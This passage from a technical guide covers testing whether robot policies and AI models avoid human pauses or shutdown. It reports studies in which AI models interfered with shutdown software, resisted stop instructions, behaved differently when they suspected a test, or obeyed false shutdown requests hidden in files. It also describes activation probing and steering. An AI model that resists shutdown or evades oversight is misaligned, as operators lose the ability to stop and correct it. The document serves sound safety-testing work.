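Route choice helps to identify the cause, but it doesn't measure how much control people have. The trainer measures that by recording the share of working time in which the operator can pause the arm. The detour cut this share from 100 to 25 per cent. Film of several operators at work gives a more reliable estimate than a drawing of the bench, because people lean, turn away and have their hands full.

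An operator within reach may still be too slow. The time left to react is

time left = time until the damage − (notice + reach + detect + brake)

Here "notice" and "reach" are the operator's times, and "detect" and "brake" are the arm's. Suppose a part becomes visibly crooked 1.5 seconds before it jams. The operator needs 0.25 seconds to notice and 0.6 to reach the button, and the arm needs 0.03 seconds to detect the press and 0.3 to brake. These add up to 1.18 seconds, leaving 0.32 to spare. If the arm learns to insert faster and the part jams after 1 second, the arm stops 0.18 seconds too late, even though the button is as close as before.

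Published figures often cover only part of this sum. *Smart Sensing and Adaptive Reasoning for Enabling Industrial Robots* cites average human reaction times of 0.25 seconds to something seen, 0.17 to a sound and 0.15 to a touch. These averages cover only the time from the signal to the start of the response, and judging whether a part is crooked probably takes longer. *HemiBot*, a paper on a rehabilitation robot, reports that the software takes about 0.033 seconds to detect an emergency stop and issue the command, but doesn't measure how long the arm takes to brake. The trainer has to measure the whole sequence on the actual machine.

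The most direct measure is a staged pause. A voice in an earpiece tells the operator at random moments to stop the arm, and the trainer records how often the arm stops in time. The prompts don't depend on the arm's mistakes, so this figure won't fall just because the arm makes fewer of them. The arm must not be able to predict the prompts. *SciHorizon-eLab* (2026) uses hidden, random timing in a related test, in which a laboratory robot has to wait until material has gone into a vessel before carrying it away. The paper reports separately how often the robot moves too early and how long it takes to respond. The workbench trainer should also separate missed stops from slow ones.

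The dummy hand measures contact force each time the arm takes the short route. These measurements also show whether the padding keeps the force below the limit, as it should. If the arm returns to the short route and then presses harder against the padding, the test has identified why the arm took the detour but has not shown that it is safe near an unpadded hand.

### How many trials

If the arm switches routes almost completely, a few trials are enough. Small differences take many more. To compare two shares p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5 per cent significance level, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, each condition needs about

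n = [1.96√(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

trials, where p is the average of p₁ and p₂.

| Shares to tell apart | Trials per condition |
|---|---|
| 90% and 50% | 20 |
| 20% and 10% | 199 |
| 70% and 60% | 356 |

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the same figure of 356 for the last row. Robot tests are often far smaller. *RoboLab* (2026) notes that ten trials leave an uncertainty of about ±30 percentage points when the true rate is near 50 per cent.

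A rare event may not appear in a test. If 100 staged pauses produce no missed stops, the true rate of missed stops could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With a thousand attempted pauses a month, that would be about 30 missed stops a month. As a rule of thumb, seeing no events in n trials rules out only rates above about 3/n.

These figures assume independent trials, but insertions in the same session share an operator, a camera position and a temperature. If each session has ten insertions and the correlation within a session is 0.1, the trainer needs 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many trials, or about 378 instead of 199. Adding short sessions with different operators would help more than making sessions longer.

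The trainer needs fewer trials if the robot starts from the same positions in both conditions, because the results can then be compared in matched pairs. Suppose that, across 100 starting positions, the robot switches from the long route to the short one in 12 cases and from the short route to the long one in 2. McNemar's test, which *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) recommends for matched comparisons, uses only these 14 changes. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 1.3 per cent of the time.

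Graded measures also require fewer trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a comparison that took 80 trials with a success-or-failure score and 18 with a continuous one. At the workbench, the number of seconds spent within reach is more informative than a yes or no for each route. The trainer can also use a test that allows the trials to end early, such as the one in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025). Repeating an ordinary test every few trials and stopping once it shows a difference produces too many false alarms.

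### People as cues for obstacles

If a contact-avoiding arm has learned to associate the sight of the operator with contact, it may keep away from the operator even when no hand is in its path. It could then look like a pause-avoiding arm in the four conditions.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a real robot that learned to rely on a misleading cue of this sort. It had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. In its training data, horizontal pulls occurred more often against a white background. In tests with a white background, it often pulled horizontally even when there was a book on top, and the top book fell. It succeeded in 44 per cent of attempts, and in 84 per cent after the researchers rebalanced the data.

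*Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) gives a formal condition for a policy that ignores such a cue. Applied to the workbench arm, it is

P(route | hand, operator) = P(route | hand)

The robot may respond to a hand in the path, but the operator's presence should not otherwise change its behavior. The trainer can test this by having the operator come and go, both with a dummy hand in the path and without one.

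If the operator's presence makes a difference, a colleague without a pause control should stand in the same place. If the arm avoids both people equally, it is responding to people in general. If it avoids the operator more, it may have learned to recognise something connected with the pauses, such as the hand-held control. The colleague and the operator should then swap roles, to check that the arm isn't just responding to one person's height or sleeves.

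The trainer can also compare the policy's output before and after covering the operator in the camera image. *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models* (2025) similarly compares original and masked images to reduce a robot's reliance on misleading cues. The covering itself may confuse the policy, so the trainer should also cover an equally large piece of wall as a control.

### Unfamiliar scenes and recognisable tests

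Padding changes the fixture's appearance as well as the force of a collision, so the arm may change its route because the fixture looks different. To help separate the two effects, the trainer can add a sham condition, covering the fixture with thin cloth that matches the padding's colour but does not cushion a collision. A switched-off copy of the second pause control can serve the same purpose. If the arm reacts as strongly to the sham as to the real change, the trainer has learned little about its response to contact or oversight.

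The arm must also still be able to do its work. Abdel Sadek and colleagues scored their agents on both goals in levels that separated the intended goal from a substitute, so they could distinguish agents that competently pursued the wrong goal from agents that were lost. At the workbench, an arm that takes the short route but drops every part has probably failed to cope with the new scene.

A robot may also behave differently because it detects a test. In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) had general-purpose AI models control a simulated robot arm in tasks with a hidden danger, such as two chemicals that must not mix. Where the models' reasoning was visible, it suggested that they suspected a test in 6 per cent of the episodes in which they controlled the arm step by step or in text. Across these episodes and others in which the models gave a single answer, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per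 cent of those in which it suspected a test and 39 per cent of the rest. In one episode, though, DeepSeek noted that it was probably in a test and still mixed the chemicals.

Alt put one or two ordinary tasks before each dangerous one to make the tests less obvious. A trainer can do the same by spreading test insertions over a normal shift. A lack of visible suspicion doesn't prove that the robot hasn't recognized the test. In all six models examined in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), simple classifiers could use the model's internal activity to tell test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance.

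A small policy without any language can also depend on signs of a test. For example, an arm may react differently to a dummy than to a real hand. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such poor generalisation and a strategic response to being tested look the same within the tests. Either way, the trainer should compare the arm's behaviour in the test with its behaviour in ordinary work. If the arm takes the long route in 95 per cent of insertions on a normal shift but only 60 per cent in the original test condition, results from the other three conditions may not be a good guide to its normal behaviour.

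### Looking inside the policy

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are large networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Since 2025, researchers have begun to read and alter these networks' activations, the numbers that pass between their layers. If a network represents the operator's reach separately from the hazard, reading and altering its activations could help show which of the two affects the robot's route.

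Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, use a linear probe, a formula that estimates a feature of the robot's behaviour from a list of activations x:

estimate = W · x + b

They fit the weights W and the constant b to labelled examples. In four VLAs, such probes recovered the position of the gripper well, but they were less accurate for the robot's next movement. To change the estimate to a target value, the researchers add the smallest sufficient shift to the activations:

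shift = (target − estimate) × W / ‖W‖²

With W = (3, 4), an estimate of 0.9 and a target of 0.4, the shift is −0.5 × (3, 4) / 25 = (−0.06, −0.08).

Buurmeijer and colleagues tested this on a real robot that had to pick up a full coffee mug. The robot took the mug by the handle in 14 per cent of 50 attempts without the shift and in 74 per cent with it. This change in behaviour is stronger evidence than the probe's accuracy, because a network can contain information it doesn't use.

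A model's activations can contain information that the model doesn't use. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, used probes to identify the type of instruction from the activations of every language-capable VLA they tested, with over 99 per cent accuracy. But when they told one of these models, π0.5, not to do a task, it completed the task anyway in 97 per cent of 30 attempts. So detecting the operator's reach from the robot's activations would not show that the arm avoids it.

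They also recorded activations while π0.5 did one task and copied them into the network during another. In simulation, the robot followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6 per cent of 1,968 episodes. A real arm did so in all 26 attempts in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. When the researchers instead inserted random changes of the same size, it did so in at most 1 in 23. When they moved the object by 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 attempts. Without copied activations, the same policy went to the new one. The copied layers therefore carried the coordinates of a movement, but the policy could normally adjust them to its visual input.

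Neither study looked for a representation of an operator or a stop control. To look for one at the workbench, a trainer would first need a policy with accessible activations and enough layers to form it. Probes fitted to the original training log would be of little use, because the hazard and the operator's reach occurred together in it. Grant and colleagues make the same point about objects and their usual locations. The trainer can instead fit probes to recordings of the test in which the operator comes and goes while the dummy hand stays in place or is left out, because these recordings include the hand and the operator's reach each without the other.

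The trainer could then fit one probe for whether an operator is within reach and another for whether the path is clear, and use them to shift the activations while the scene stays the same. If the arm returns to the short route when the activations indicate that no operator is within reach, but not when they indicate a clear path or are shifted randomly by the same amount, its policy probably responds to the operator and not to the hand. If the arm returns only when the activations indicate a clear path, avoiding contact is the better explanation.

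A sparse autoencoder can help when the trainer doesn't know what to look for. It breaks the activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) compares such features with events in the robot's recorded behaviour. A workbench trainer could try to find features that become active when the operator steps closer, then suppress them to see whether the route changes.

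A probe can fail because the information is spread across the network in a way that a linear formula can't recover, so a failed probe doesn't prove that the policy doesn't use information about the operator. The trainer would learn little from copying all the activations from a short-route run, because that could just replay the short movement. The trainer has to shift the activations so that as little as possible changes apart from the estimate of the operator's reach, and judge the effect from complete insertions by the running arm.

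## Judging reported cases of robots resisting shutdown

People who read that a robot resisted shutdown usually can't test the robot, but they can ask whether a person decided to stop it, what else could explain its response, and how much control people lost.

### The robot dog

In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a large language model (LLM) controlled a robot dog whose task was to patrol a room. The model received input from the dog's camera and sent movement commands. The room contained a big red button labeled "DOG SHUTDOWN". If somebody pressed it, the robot would shut down on its next action.

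When the model saw a person press the button, it sometimes interfered with the software that would have carried out the shutdown. It acted to prevent shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the physical dog and in 52 of 100 simulated trials. If the trials were independent, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are roughly 11 to 60 per cent and 42 to 62 per cent. The behaviour can therefore occur on real hardware, but ten physical trials are too few for a useful estimate of how often it does. The difference between 30 and 52 per cent may be due to chance.

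An explicit instruction to allow shutdown reduced the resistance in simulation but did not eliminate it. Palisade Research's summary gives no figure for the reduction.

The only stop in the summary is one that a person triggers. It mentions no comparison with an automatic shutdown, such as one caused by an overheating motor, in which a hazard is present but nobody makes a decision. The dog's model may have resisted because a person wanted it to stop, or because any shutdown would have cut the patrol short. Three further conditions would help to separate these explanations:

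- The dog shuts down automatically at the same point in the patrol.
- A person presses a similar button that does nothing.
- A person presses the shutdown button after the patrol has ended.

If the model interfered with automatic shutdowns as often as with those triggered by a person, it would probably not be responding to the human decision. Whether or not it is, the person who pressed the button loses control of the robot dog.

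### Why this differs from a learned detour

A penalty for contact, a penalty for pauses or a fixed habit would explain the workbench arm's logged movements equally well. The robot dog's behaviour is easier to interpret because interfering with shutdown software does not help with an ordinary patrol. Even one such action just after a person presses the button is strong evidence that the model was responding to the coming shutdown.

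The language model can also work out what a button does from its label, before anyone has stopped it. An arm that learns from reward doesn't need to know what a button is, but it does need experience of the consequences. Riedl and Harrison, for example, describe an agent that locks a door and discovers that this leads to longer trials and more reward. Because the language model doesn't need such experience, a clean training log for the robot's movements doesn't guarantee anything about what the model will do.

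Interference with stopping software is obvious only if that software has no part in the robot's normal work. In Chen and colleagues' tripwire system, the agent rewrites its own stopping rule with every command. Someone reviewing the log would have to judge whether a rewrite was a sensible adjustment or a way to avoid being stopped.

The dog's model also detected the button press and could act before the shutdown took effect. A well-designed emergency stop would remove this opportunity because its hardware acts on the drive power without waiting for the model. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on interrupting AI agents, notes that a model's output has no effect until a program executes it. A designer can therefore deny the model's commands access to the shutdown software. This would not prevent the model from walking the dog away from a person about to press the button, which would look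 much more like the arm's detour.

### The same conflict without a robot

The robot study follows a much larger one in text-only environments. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Each model had to solve a series of maths problems, running a command to receive the next one. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of this command would shut the model down. The researchers counted a trial as resistance if the model got around the shutdown and kept solving problems.

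According to Thorstad's summary, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of trials when nobody had told them to allow it. When the user's message told them to allow it, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of trials when told that shutdown came first even if it interfered with the task, and in 2 per cent when told that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

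Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. Developers put standing instructions in the system prompt, which is supposed to outrank anything the user types. In the worst case, a model interfered with the shutdown 97 per cent of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. A robot manufacturer would naturally put such an instruction in the system prompt, so any test should put it there as well.

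### Ambiguous instructions

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers ambiguous instructions as a simpler explanation for shutdown resistance than a drive to survive. The company's interpretability team built a similar environment and studied its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The user had asked the model to finish the maths problems and to allow shutdown, without making clear which mattered more.

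The team ran 1,000 episodes in each of these conditions and counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as non-compliance:

| What the model was told | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
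| To shut down only after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

Gemini often tried to submit its answers early or save its work, which Schlatter and colleagues would not have counted as resistance. The 7 per cent in the first row therefore does not mean that it sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93 per cent of episodes.

The last row is the most informative. The shutdown remains but no longer prevents the model from finishing, which resembles the test that Kenton and colleagues propose for whether an agent values something for its own sake. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, in 500 samples each, so the models probably resisted in order to complete the task. Schlatter and colleagues' title also attributes the resistance to incomplete tasks.

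The model's written reasoning supports the same explanation but is weaker evidence. When Gemini failed to comply despite the advance warning, it wrote that it had to complete its task or at least save its progress. In 89 per cent of these episodes, its reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. Some of the resistance may therefore have been an attempt to solve a puzzle.

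BlueDot, which runs short research projects in AI safety, published a one-week replication with o4-mini using Palisade Research's code. When instructed to allow shutdown, the model resisted in about 15 of 100 runs, compared with 23.4 per cent in the original study. With Google DeepMind's wording, it resisted in none of 100 runs, though the true rate could still be about 3 per cent. The replication tested only one model, but it reproduced both earlier findings.

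The clarified wording may not work for every model. Google DeepMind tested it on three models but not on Grok 4, which had responded least to instructions. Google DeepMind says that resistance could reappear in a modified environment and that its results do not rule out a mild preference for self-preservation. When it tried Palisade Research's clarified prompts in its environment, they were less effective than its own.

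A commenter on the post disputes that ambiguity explains the results. The commenter argues that the models had worked out that staying on would help them finish, and set this reasoning aside only when an explicit instruction outweighed it. Because staying on helps with almost any task, the commenter expects the same reasoning to appear elsewhere as models improve. One of the researchers replies that the results fit a narrower account, in which a model avoids shutdown only because it would prevent the model from completing its specific task.

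A robot's operator has reason to worry whether the robot resists shutdown to survive or to finish its task. A model that prevents a shutdown to finish its patrol meets the definition of oversight evasion even if it has no wish to survive, because it chose that action to make the human's stop less effective. The difference in motive matters mainly for choosing a remedy. If the resistance comes from a conflict between the patrol and the shutdown, clearly stating which takes priority should reduce it.

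### Newer models and doubtful requests

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues reported a broader test with newer models in *ShutdownMod* (October 2026). They inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents doing software work and asked seven models to respond. The recordings came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from real sessions between developers and an AI assistant. The researchers tried six wordings of the request at ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests.

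The models could check by digital signature whether the request came from their authorised operator. They failed to comply, by postponing, refusing or carrying on with the work, in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent in the developers' sessions. This is a much milder failure than interfering with a shutdown mechanism, so these rates aren't comparable with those for the robot dog.

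Before adding the signature check, Biyani and colleagues had run a smaller test in which requests arrived as plain text. They also hid false shutdown requests in files and query results that the models read during their work, where the right response was to ignore them. The results on Terminal-Bench were:

| Model | Ignored a genuine request, with signature check | Ignored a genuine request, without check | Obeyed a false request, without check |
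|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without the check, a model that ignores a stop request may only be responding to the risk of forged commands. A robot that accepts spoken or networked stop commands has the same problem, since it may be unable to tell whether a command came from its operator. A stop command is less open to doubt when a person presses a physical button.

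Doubt about whether a request was genuine does not explain every failure. In the developers' sessions, 60.8 per cent of non-compliant responses, or a little under 1 per cent of all responses, came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some failures were probably misunderstandings of the response format, because in 18.5 per cent of the non-compliant responses the model agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing.

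Other models' outputs gave unfinished work as the reason. One model treated a budget warning as a deadline, writing "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Biyani and colleagues used another model to classify such statements and caution that the classifications do not establish the models' motives.

### How far the evidence reaches

Thorstad accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations and that some future ones probably will too. He denies that this makes it likely they would resist when their actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe. He gives four reasons, all concerning the maths experiment:

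- Nothing in the task would have caused significant harm.
- It was a single study of a single task.
- The problem lay largely with one of thirteen models, Grok 4.
- Clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in Google DeepMind's tests.

The first reason is strong and applies equally to the robot dog and to ShutdownMod. The second is now somewhat weaker because ShutdownMod covered many tasks and found that every model failed to comply in at least one scenario, though mostly at low rates. The third is right only for models told to allow shutdown, because o3 and GPT-5 also resisted in most trials without that instruction.

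On the fourth, Thorstad cites the condition in which a newer model would replace the old one as evidence that giving a reason for the shutdown helps. But Google DeepMind added the threat of replacement to an instruction that had already produced full compliance. The threat did not bring the resistance back, but this result doesn't show whether an explanation would reduce resistance.

*The Law of Stop* draws a stronger conclusion from the same experiments. It calls the concern about resistance "no longer speculative" and stresses that the behaviour appears in models from several companies. This conflicts less with Thorstad's reading than it seems to, because Thorstad addresses the risk of catastrophe, while the legal paper addresses whether resistance occurs at all. Factory operators who let a language model direct a robot need to know whether it will stop when somebody presses the button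 during ordinary work. The existing experiments justify testing this before the robot enters service, with the same model, instructions and stop control it will have there.

### Trained movement without a language model

A limited search found no published case of a physical robot whose trained motion policy avoided human intervention itself. The closest example is the simulated lander that Pronovost and colleagues trained, but in that case the stop and the hazard occurred together.

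Simpler simulations separate avoiding an interruption from avoiding damage. *Off-Switch*, the grid world in which two of Langlois and Everitt's four algorithms disabled the interruption, comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports that an uninterrupted attempt scores 42 points by the direct 8-step route and 38 by a 12-step detour via the button that disables the interruption. If an interrupted attempt earns nothing, the 50 per cent risk of interruption lowers the direct route's average to 21 points, which makes the detour better. The interruption prevents no damage in this world, so an agent that takes the detour to earn more reward is avoiding the interruption itself.

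It is an open question whether robots that learn to move through a real workplace do the same. The robot dog case doesn't settle this, because a language model that could read the label chose the dog's actions.

The lack of a known case is weak evidence that the behaviour is rare. Suppose 20 laboratories each train one arm with a penalty for interventions, and each arm has a 50 per cent chance of learning to evade its operator. If a laboratory has only a 2 per cent chance of running a test that would reveal this, the probability that none of them finds a case is

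(1 − 0.5 × 0.02)²⁰ = 0.82

These numbers are invented, but the chance of detection may well be low, because a detour like the workbench arm's would have appeared as a fall in interventions in the studies that penalised takeovers.
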